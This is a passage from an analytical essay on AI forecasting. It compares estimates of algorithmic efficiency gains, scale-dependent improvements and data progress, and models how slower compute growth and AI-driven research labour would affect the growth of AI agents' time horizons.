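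Several later estimates are higher. The table shows the ones the essay collects, along with Ho's own best guess.

| Estimate | Gain per year | OOMs a year | Range of yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 0.48 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 0.48 | 2–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6 | 0.78 | 2–50 |
| The same study, direct comparison of models | 10 | 1.0 | 2–400 |
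| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 1.3 | 2–200 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 1.0 | 2–50 |

The ranges in the last two rows are 80% intervals around a personal judgement, while the range for the direct comparison is the spread of individual results. Ho's guess also includes gains from training after the main run, which the 2024 estimate left out.

Direct comparisons often rest on a few AI models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 240 million. Statistical models avoid such implausible estimates but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 model assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date, and Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption the growth rate could be up to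 nine times slower.

Most of these methods also assume that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If it does, we can use the compute saved at a fixed level of capability to work out how much capability would increase with a fixed amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates both quantities, but it had too few models of different sizes to test whether the savings depend on scale.

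### Taking the improvements out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular improvements and compared how much compute they needed.

The largest improvement came from replacing LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) with the Transformer. LSTMs, which many leading language models used before 2017, process text one word at a time. The Transformer, the basis of nearly all later language models, processes the words of a passage together. Gundlach and colleagues also tested smaller changes, such as different ways of representing word order, keeping a model's internal numbers in a stable range, and adjusting the model during training. Most of these reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

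A modern Transformer with all the tested changes was measured to be 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, whereas multiplying the separately measured savings implied 21.7 times. In orders of magnitude, the separate gains sum to 1.34 but the measured total was only 0.90, so adding them overstated the total by about half.

Adding published estimates for untested improvements raised the total gain at small scale to about 76-fold, still far below the 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold. Either that estimate was much too high, or most of the gain appears only in larger models.

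Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that a separate team at the University of Chicago sorted improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help little, or hurt, until a model is large. On a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (adjustable numbers), three improvements of the first kind together gave a gain of about 3.5. One of the three, FlashAttention, mainly saves time rather than arithmetic, so the saving in operations may be smaller. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training at this size, though several large models use it. The team took its estimate of the Transformer's gain at large scale, 10 to 50, from the literature.

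Josephson concludes that improvements that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That figure relies heavily on how the team classified improvements from published papers, since they did not test most of those improvements at several sizes.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues did run several sizes. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and measured each model's loss, the error in its predictions of the next piece of text. Some of that error is unavoidable, and they put this floor at 1.9. For the rest they fitted

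loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with the design choices of 2017, and 0.093 for a modern one.

An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33, to match a 2017-style Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.33. Each order of magnitude of compute adds a third of an order of magnitude to the measured algorithmic gain, even without new algorithms. In a coupled product, this would be a coupling coefficient of about 0.33. By contrast, changes to the Transformer since 2017 have hardly altered its scaling exponent.

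A second improvement, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, depends on scale in a different way. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 divides it equally between model size and training data. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, following the older rule took almost no more compute than the newer one at the scale of 2017, but 3.7 times as much at the scale of 2023. This estimate assumes that developers followed the two rules, which is unclear for many models.

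The table shows how the gains relative to an LSTM add up for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023.

| Source of gain | Factor | OOMs | Share | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% | Yes |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% | No |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% | |

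The first two improvements together gave a gain of about 77-fold at 2017's compute levels and 1,300-fold at 2023's. This 17-fold increase came from larger training runs, which needed one old design and one corrected rule, although it looks like six years of steady algorithmic progress.

The split between compute and algorithms depends on the baseline. If developers keep training the same modern Transformers with more compute, their algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to an earlier Transformer. At the study's assumed compute growth of 4.1-fold, or 0.61 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a year, effective compute for these same models grows by 0.82 OOMs a year with the LSTM as the baseline and 0.61 with the earlier Transformer.

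Either count is valid if the forecaster sticks to one baseline. An OOM of compute removes 14% of an LSTM's avoidable loss and 19% of a modern Transformer's, so an OOM measured against the LSTM brings a smaller benefit. Taking the rate of algorithmic progress from the LSTM baseline and the benefit of each OOM from the Transformer baseline would add about 0.85 OOMs over four years that Transformer developers would not see. Aschenbrenner risks this error because he supports his rate of 0.5 OOMs a year with the 2012–2023 estimate, which spans the switch from LSTMs, but judges the benefit of each OOM from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all Transformers.

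The evidence for scale dependence is good at small sizes but weak at large ones, because the largest experiments used roughly 10^17 operations and the figures for 2023 extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond that. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction would put the total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at 10^16 operations. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent improvements made up most of the total in every version that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

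### Better data

The efficiency estimates rarely separate better methods from better training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) objects that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for all progress not explained by compute. Millidge thinks much of it comes from better data. Developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text, and then to text written for training by experts or other models. Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that changes to methods were becoming more important again.

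Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim by training models with combinations of seven recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered scrape of the web. The training runs used up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

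Better data gave a gain of 12.0 with the recipe held at its 2019 version, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7 with the data held at its 2019 version. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, because a fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

But the gains in compute didn't multiply, so effects that add up in benchmark scores don't necessarily add up in OOMs of compute. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, or 1.65 OOMs. When Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, which is 1.18 OOMs. Adding the separate gains in OOMs again gives too high a total, this time by 40%, close to the excess that Gundlach and colleagues found among changes to the model.

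The joint rate of 0.20 OOMs a year is much lower than the estimates from released models. Small experiments would miss gains that appear only at scale, and these experiments also left out synthetic text and text written by paid experts. Patel and Han consider it plausible that data matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good, but they did not test this.

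Data quality could also explain some progress that scale-dependent algorithms can't. Epoch AI's essay points out that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so an algorithm whose benefit grows with compute would have contributed little.

### What "algorithmic progress" contains

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes divides algorithmic progress into five parts. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, increased efficiency by less than a factor of 10 between 2018 and early 2026. The second part is improvements that let models handle longer texts, which he doesn't try to quantify. The other three are better data, engineering for particular hardware, and changes that he thinks don't fit on a scale of efficiency, such as training on human ratings.

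Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware reduced the cost by a factor of 6, learning methods by 5, engineering by 2.5 and data by 8. These multiply to 600, close to the actual ratio of 589, but he offers them only as one plausible split. Calling the whole reduction algorithmic would wrongly include the effect of cheaper hardware.

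He suspects a similar error in Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency improves fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. If its engineers get back to 60%, they might reasonably record a 1.5-fold improvement. But a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% would count that gain twice by multiplying by 1.5.

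Gains from shorter number formats can also be counted twice. Nvidia counts them as gains in hardware speed, but a laboratory has to change its software before it can train with these formats, and may count the same gains as software progress.

An early version of Byrnes's argument allowed up to a factor of 20 for engineering of this kind. A reader replied that the right figure was about 2, because the share of peak speed that large training runs achieve has barely changed. It was 30% for a 2019 system on a single chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure the reader listed was 55%.

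Byrnes accepted these figures and rewrote the passage. He still thinks a factor of 20 is possible for a fixed set of chips if the first version of the software was careless. The factor of 2 is more relevant to a forecast, because developers keep changing their chips and have to redo much of the work each time. If training compute means operations actually performed, the factor of 2 shouldn't count as algorithmic progress either, because using a chip better makes it perform more operations.

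The same reader argued that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues covered too little, listing more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that they had not tested. A member of the research team answered that the study, like the estimate it was meant to explain, covers only the period up to the first half of 2023. It therefore doesn't show how fast methods have improved since then.

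Byrnes and the reader also disagreed about Gopher, a DeepMind model family from 2021. Gopher used about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 used to reach the same score on a common-sense test. The reader credited better methods, while Byrnes pointed to data, since DeepMind had 2.1 terabytes of books and the other two had about 0.1. Nobody has trained Gopher's design on the smaller dataset, so the tenfold gain could come from either methods or data.

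Distillation, in which a large model helps to train a small one, can cause gains that depend on compute to be counted as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a larger model, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation can reproduce an existing ability with less compute, but a developer who wants a better model than any that exists has no stronger model to distill.

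### Unhobbling has no unit

Situational Awareness describes several kinds of unhobbling, the changes that let a model use abilities it already has, and each kind has its own measure. Human raters preferred a small model trained on human feedback to one more than 100 times larger without it, a gain that is easy to express in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of model size. Software that lets a model plan and check its work raised the share of real programming problems solved from about 2% with GPT-4 alone to 14–23%. That gain is hard to express in OOMs without knowing how much larger GPT-4 would have had to be to solve 14% by itself, and impossible if no amount of extra compute would have been enough.

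Reasoning models are the most important recent case. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The models learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they respond. Epoch AI's essay puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly a factor of 10 on science and mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this gain as comparable to that from the Transformer on some benchmarks.

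Forecasters can easily count part of the gain from reinforcement learning twice. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 operations on ordinary training and the same again on reinforcement learning, and the resulting model performs as well as one given ten times as much ordinary training. Effective compute has risen by 1 order of magnitude (OOM). Doubling the training compute accounts for 0.3 OOMs of that, so the new method contributed 0.7. A forecaster who adds 0.3 for compute and a full 1.0 for reinforcement learning gets 1.3, which is too high because the 1.0 already includes the extra compute.

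Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses at run time. A model that thinks for longer scores better, so a study that compares benchmark scores with training compute will count the improvement as algorithmic. Aschenbrenner mentions a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs more compute during play had about the same effect as 1 OOM more in training. He considers what would follow if the same ratio held for language models, but no general ratio exists.

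The philosopher Toby Ord has stressed how quickly these inputs must grow. Typical charts show a reasoning model's accuracy rising in a straight line only because they plot the number of words it writes on a logarithmic scale. Each equal step in accuracy therefore takes several times as much computation as the last. The exponents above imply the same for ordinary training, but a developer pays for training once and for run-time compute every time someone uses the model.

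Ord also estimated in October 2025 that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They could do this because reinforcement learning started as a negligible part of that cost. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. On this account, part of the recent progress came from scaling that added little to the total cost, which developers could do only once.

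Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, so a method that is too expensive to use widely may be affordable a year later.

### The 2024 projections against the record

Aschenbrenner projected that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. By late November 2026, 3.7 years later, each should have grown by 1.85 OOMs. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, near the middle of the range he cites, so by his projection the largest training run should now take about 1.4 × 10^27 operations.

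The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. That was slightly ahead of the projection at the time, but no larger run has been confirmed since, and developers publish little about their newest models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forum analysis, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026, which would be very close to the projection.

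The table's low figure for algorithmic efficiency is the small-scale rate from Patel and Han, and its high figure is Ho's best guess.

| Gain since GPT-4, in OOMs | Projected | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.85 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.85 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Effective compute | 3.7 | 2.1 | 5.5 |

The projected sum is near the middle of the range, but this supports the projection only weakly, because the range covers 3.4 orders of magnitude and would also fit a forecast ten times higher or lower. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from algorithms. The high estimate also includes training after the main run, some of which Aschenbrenner counts as unhobbling and leaves out of the sum.

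Computing capacity has followed Aschenbrenner's rate more clearly than the training runs have. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 0.52 OOMs a year. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, ten times as many as were used to train Grok 4. That would be 2.4 OOMs above GPT-4, within the 2 to 3 that he expected by the end of 2027.

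Developers had meanwhile changed how they used their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from late 2024 that ever larger initial training runs no longer gave enough benefit, and then the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, and focused on reinforcement learning and other later training of a smaller model.

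AI progress sped up, though someone who tracked only the size of initial training runs would have expected it to slow down. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Time horizons, the length of task an AI agent completes at a fixed success rate, show a similar trend. *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and China* lists 38 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 90 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached 186 minutes in April.

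This is the clearest case of substitution in AI so far, but total compute kept growing. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. The companies moved money from one use to others while their budgets grew, so the episode can't show what would have happened if those budgets had stopped growing.

The index also does not yet show the slowdown that Ord's argument about reinforcement learning suggests. Epoch AI still described the index's rise as linear in November 2026, a year after Ord judged that the cheap part of the scale-up was over. Better data, new methods and larger budgets may have replaced cheap scaling, but no published measurement separates their contributions.

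## Forecasts of AI progress if compute growth slows

No leading AI developer's computing budget has yet stopped growing for long, so forecasts of what would happen if one did depend on models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents the most explicit model. It forecasts the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of software task they can complete half the time. The forecast uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (0.52 orders of magnitude a year).

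### From compute to time horizon

The model starts with

Y = F(A × C),

where Y is the time horizon in minutes, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. Because A and C appear only as a product, an OOM of either has the same effect on Y:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A).

Here ε is the number of OOMs of time horizon gained for each OOM of effective compute. So far, the model is an ordinary additive extrapolation.

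The second equation adds the coupling. Economists use this form to describe how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas for better algorithms. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires

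growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If growth in experimental compute slows, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than additional experiments can offset. Algorithmic progress then slows until the growth in experiments again keeps up with the rising difficulty. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of this adjustment takes only months when compute is growing at its recent rate.

They also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute. C and E then grow at the same rate, g, and

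growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Only g varies on the right side of the equation, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. The ratio λ/β is the coupling coefficient between compute and algorithms, and all algorithmic progress in this model depends on compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year (0.60 OOMs), time horizons should grow by

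0.454 × 1.95 × 0.60 = 0.53 OOMs a year,

which means doubling every 6.8 months. This is very close to the seven months METR measured, though both estimates are uncertain enough that the match is partly luck.

### What the test covers

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained several sizes of model with nearly the same algorithms, so A is constant within a family. If F is also a power law, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

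Most of the time horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama models were also tested on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does it. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark.

The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate how much compute each model would have needed to reach its loss with the best balance of model size and data. With these adjusted figures, R² rose to 0.949.

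This is good evidence about F, at least for two families of models, but it is no evidence about the coupling, because algorithms don't change within a family. The steady growth from 2019 to 2025 isn't evidence about the coupling either. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models could also produce a constant slope. Their central result, that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, therefore depends on the assumption that a shortage of experiments is what limits research on algorithms.

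### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's compute from the company's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep rising at the 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

If compute growth slows, the model forecasts a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stays on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

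The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it remains to be made when the slowdown begins. Halving growth only doubles the remaining wait, so a four-year delay to a milestone forecast for 2029 implies that growth falls by much more than half.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. They also tried letting ε fall as compute grows, which fitted the model families slightly better (R² of 0.972). The delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability then rose from two years to seven, because each order of magnitude of effective compute extended the horizon by less, and more orders of magnitude had to come after the slowdown. A slight bend in the line therefore changes the delay greatly, and there are too few data to show whether the bend is real.

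### Independent or coupled

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the coupling. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows by 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. The last column of the table gives the time needed to gain 4.3 OOMs of effective compute, which takes four years if growth doesn't slow.

| Compute growth | Algorithms | Effective compute, OOMs a year | Loss of growth | Years to gain 4.3 OOMs |
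|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Either case | 1.08 | – | 4 |
| Halved | Independent | 0.78 | 28% | 5.5 |
| Halved | Fully coupled | 0.54 | 50% | 8 |
| Stopped | Independent | 0.48 | 56% | 9 |
| Stopped | Fully coupled | Falls towards 0 | Approaches 100% | Far longer |

If compute stops growing in the coupled case, algorithmic progress fades gradually, because researchers can still run as many experiments as before. With E constant, the second equation gives

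A = (1 + β × r × t)^(1/β),

where r is the initial growth rate in natural logarithms (1.10 for a threefold gain a year), t is the number of years, and A starts at 1. If β is 1, algorithms become 6.5 times as efficient over the next five years, compared with 243 times on the old trend. By then they are improving by about 17% a year.

Algorithms also depend on compute in a second way, because a better training method improves a model only when someone uses compute to train with it. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency (A) by compute (C) hides this, since it treats every training operation a developer has ever run as if it used today's algorithms. One modeller corrected for this by counting each operation at the efficiency of the algorithms in use at the time. In simulations, permanently cutting a company's research compute to a tenth made progress about six times slower in the median case, with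 an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Such a cut is more drastic than a stall, and the result depends on researchers' guesses about how much they rely on experiments.

### Research labour and AI labour

Experiments also need people to think of them and write the code. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E in the second equation with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is research labour and α is its weight. With a weight of 0.67, taken from the same study of OpenAI as λ/β, the result is

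growth of Y = ε × (1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of labour).

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour reduces the slowdown only slightly, despite its large weight, because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

AI could make effective labour grow much faster than hiring does. In the equation, halving compute growth from 0.60 to 0.30 OOMs a year lowers the sum in brackets by 1.31 × 0.30 = 0.39 OOMs. To offset that, labour growth would have to rise by 0.39/0.64 = 0.62 OOMs a year, from 1.6-fold to almost sevenfold annually. If compute stopped growing, labour would have to grow about 28-fold a year.

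Other modellers use similar equations. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the compute used to run research tests. Making researchers 3.5 times as productive then doubles software progress, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. In a July note, METR (2026) also guessed that a 3.5-fold gain for researchers would double the pace of research and development.

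Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a much higher figure by asking what would double overall AI progress. If training compute, which supplies part of that progress, keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the gain in labour productivity, so researchers have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report gains of about 12 times.

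Some evidence supports these large numbers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, described in the company's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic's engineers also produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

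Experiments give smaller but more reliable estimates of how much AI speeds up research. In the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a model fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups used AI, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. But the study covers only one task, which has a clear score, and it limits human hours, which aren't the scarce input if researchers are waiting for chips.

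Whether AI labour could keep algorithms improving with no growth in compute at all depends on how quickly it feeds on its own gains. Suppose each OOM of algorithmic efficiency adds θ OOMs of effective research labour, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. With experimental compute constant, the growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(αλθ − β).

Growth speeds up if the exponent is positive and fades if it is negative. On the OpenAI estimates, the exponent is positive when 0.64 × θ is greater than 1, which requires θ to be above about 1.6. If a tenfold gain in efficiency only lets the company run ten times as many AI researchers, θ is 1 and progress fades. Progress continues only if those researchers also become considerably more capable.

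The case where progress feeds on itself is often called a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues assume it does not happen, so their forecast applies only until one begins. The threshold of 1.6 is rough because it rests on the assumption that labour and experiments combine as a product. Whitfill and Wu made two estimates of how easily labour can replace compute, one showing easy substitution and the other none. If labour cannot replace compute, a thousand brilliant AI researchers sharing the same chips would soon run out of useful work.

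### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI labour comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

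The main public measurement of the recent acceleration in AI progress uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

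If so, the assumption that only compute drives algorithmic progress looks wrong. Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Under the compute-only equations, experimental compute would have to grow about 50-fold a year instead of fourfold to keep the index growing at 1.9 times its old rate while training compute stays on trend, and no company can sustain that for long.

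A temporary acceleration is easier to explain. If λ is 1, a one-off jump in experimental compute to about three times its trend would initially be enough to cause one, and the effect would fade over the following year or so as ideas got harder to find. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such a jump, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

Tadepalli makes the related argument that if AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives Anthropic a strong incentive to increase research compute in the same proportion. Greenblatt's equation would then attribute 55% of the acceleration to labour and 45% to compute. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

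This calculation estimates how much extra research compute Anthropic had reason to use, but public evidence doesn't show how much it actually used. If chips were scarce or expensive, the company would have added less, and AI labour would account for more of the speedup. But if Tadepalli is right, AI labour sped up progress partly by making extra compute worth buying, and much of the gain would disappear if that compute were unavailable.

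Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of individual bottlenecks (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Forecasters would need that analysis most to estimate the effect of slower compute growth, so readers can't settle the question from the published report.

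The public estimate also varies with the method. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz notes that, from released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and the rate was otherwise unchanged. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on including Anthropic's internal models. The index is also based on benchmarks made up of tasks with clear answers, and models are nearing the maximum scores on them.

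Some acceleration seems likely, and AI probably caused a good part of it. METR had unusually deep access, and its conclusion fits the staff reports and the pilot. This is much weaker evidence that AI labour could replace compute, because Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fast at the time. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

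Forecasters have still changed their predicted dates substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect AI to reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather have AI do its research without humans than have the best human researchers do it without AI.

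### Time horizons since the forecast

Time horizons have grown faster than the 2025 forecast assumed. On the list of scores cited earlier, the record rose from 38 minutes in August 2025 to 186 minutes in April 2026, doubling every three and a half months. If it had doubled every seven months, the April figure would have been 84 minutes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's newest update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the earlier version of METR's plot showed a doubling every four months, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

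If the time horizon of AI doubles every four months instead of every seven, AI could reach a milestone before the slowdown starts. At the beginning of 2026, the longest measured horizon at 50% reliability was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take about five more doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach it around the end of 2028, close to the forecast date of 2029. At four months per doubling, AI would reach it in autumn 2027, before OpenAI's projected compute falls below its trend, so the four-year delay would disappear.

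This result undermines the method of projecting past horizon growth per unit of compute growth into the future. The rate of horizon growth roughly doubled, and although the exact growth of research compute is uncertain, nothing suggests that growth in training compute sped up to match. New training methods, especially reinforcement learning, are a likely reason for the faster horizon growth. The result doesn't refute the link between compute growth and horizon growth, since compute kept growing throughout.

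The newest time horizons are also harder to measure. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January, had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

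Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

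Internal research is messier than benchmark tasks, so some gap between AI's performance on the two is unsurprising. The gap matters because AI labour would have to do such research to replace compute. If AI is improving more slowly at real research than at benchmark tasks, a forecaster who uses the benchmark trend will expect AI to make up for missing chips sooner than it can.

### Which input could slow first

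A laboratory's training compute is the product of the world's AI compute, the laboratory's share of it, and the fraction of that share it uses for training. The last two can't exceed 100%, so their growth has to stop, and the end of this kind of trend has been the easiest to foresee.

Epoch AI reports that the leading laboratories own less than half of the world's AI compute, but that Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the total. Suppose a laboratory's compute triples each year while the world's doubles. Its share is then multiplied by 1.5 each year, so a laboratory that starts with 10% would own all the world's AI compute in under six years. Its growth would have to slow towards the world's rate well before then.

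AI developers could also keep training compute growing for a while by using a larger share of their compute for training. In 2025, Epoch AI expected this to sustain fivefold annual growth for another one or two years, even if spending on compute slowed. Moving chips from experiments to training would keep the most visible trend going but leave less compute for research on algorithms. Someone who tracked only the size of training runs could therefore miss the start of a slowdown.

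The same analysis predicted that total compute would slow because larger projects take longer to build. The table gives its estimates.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
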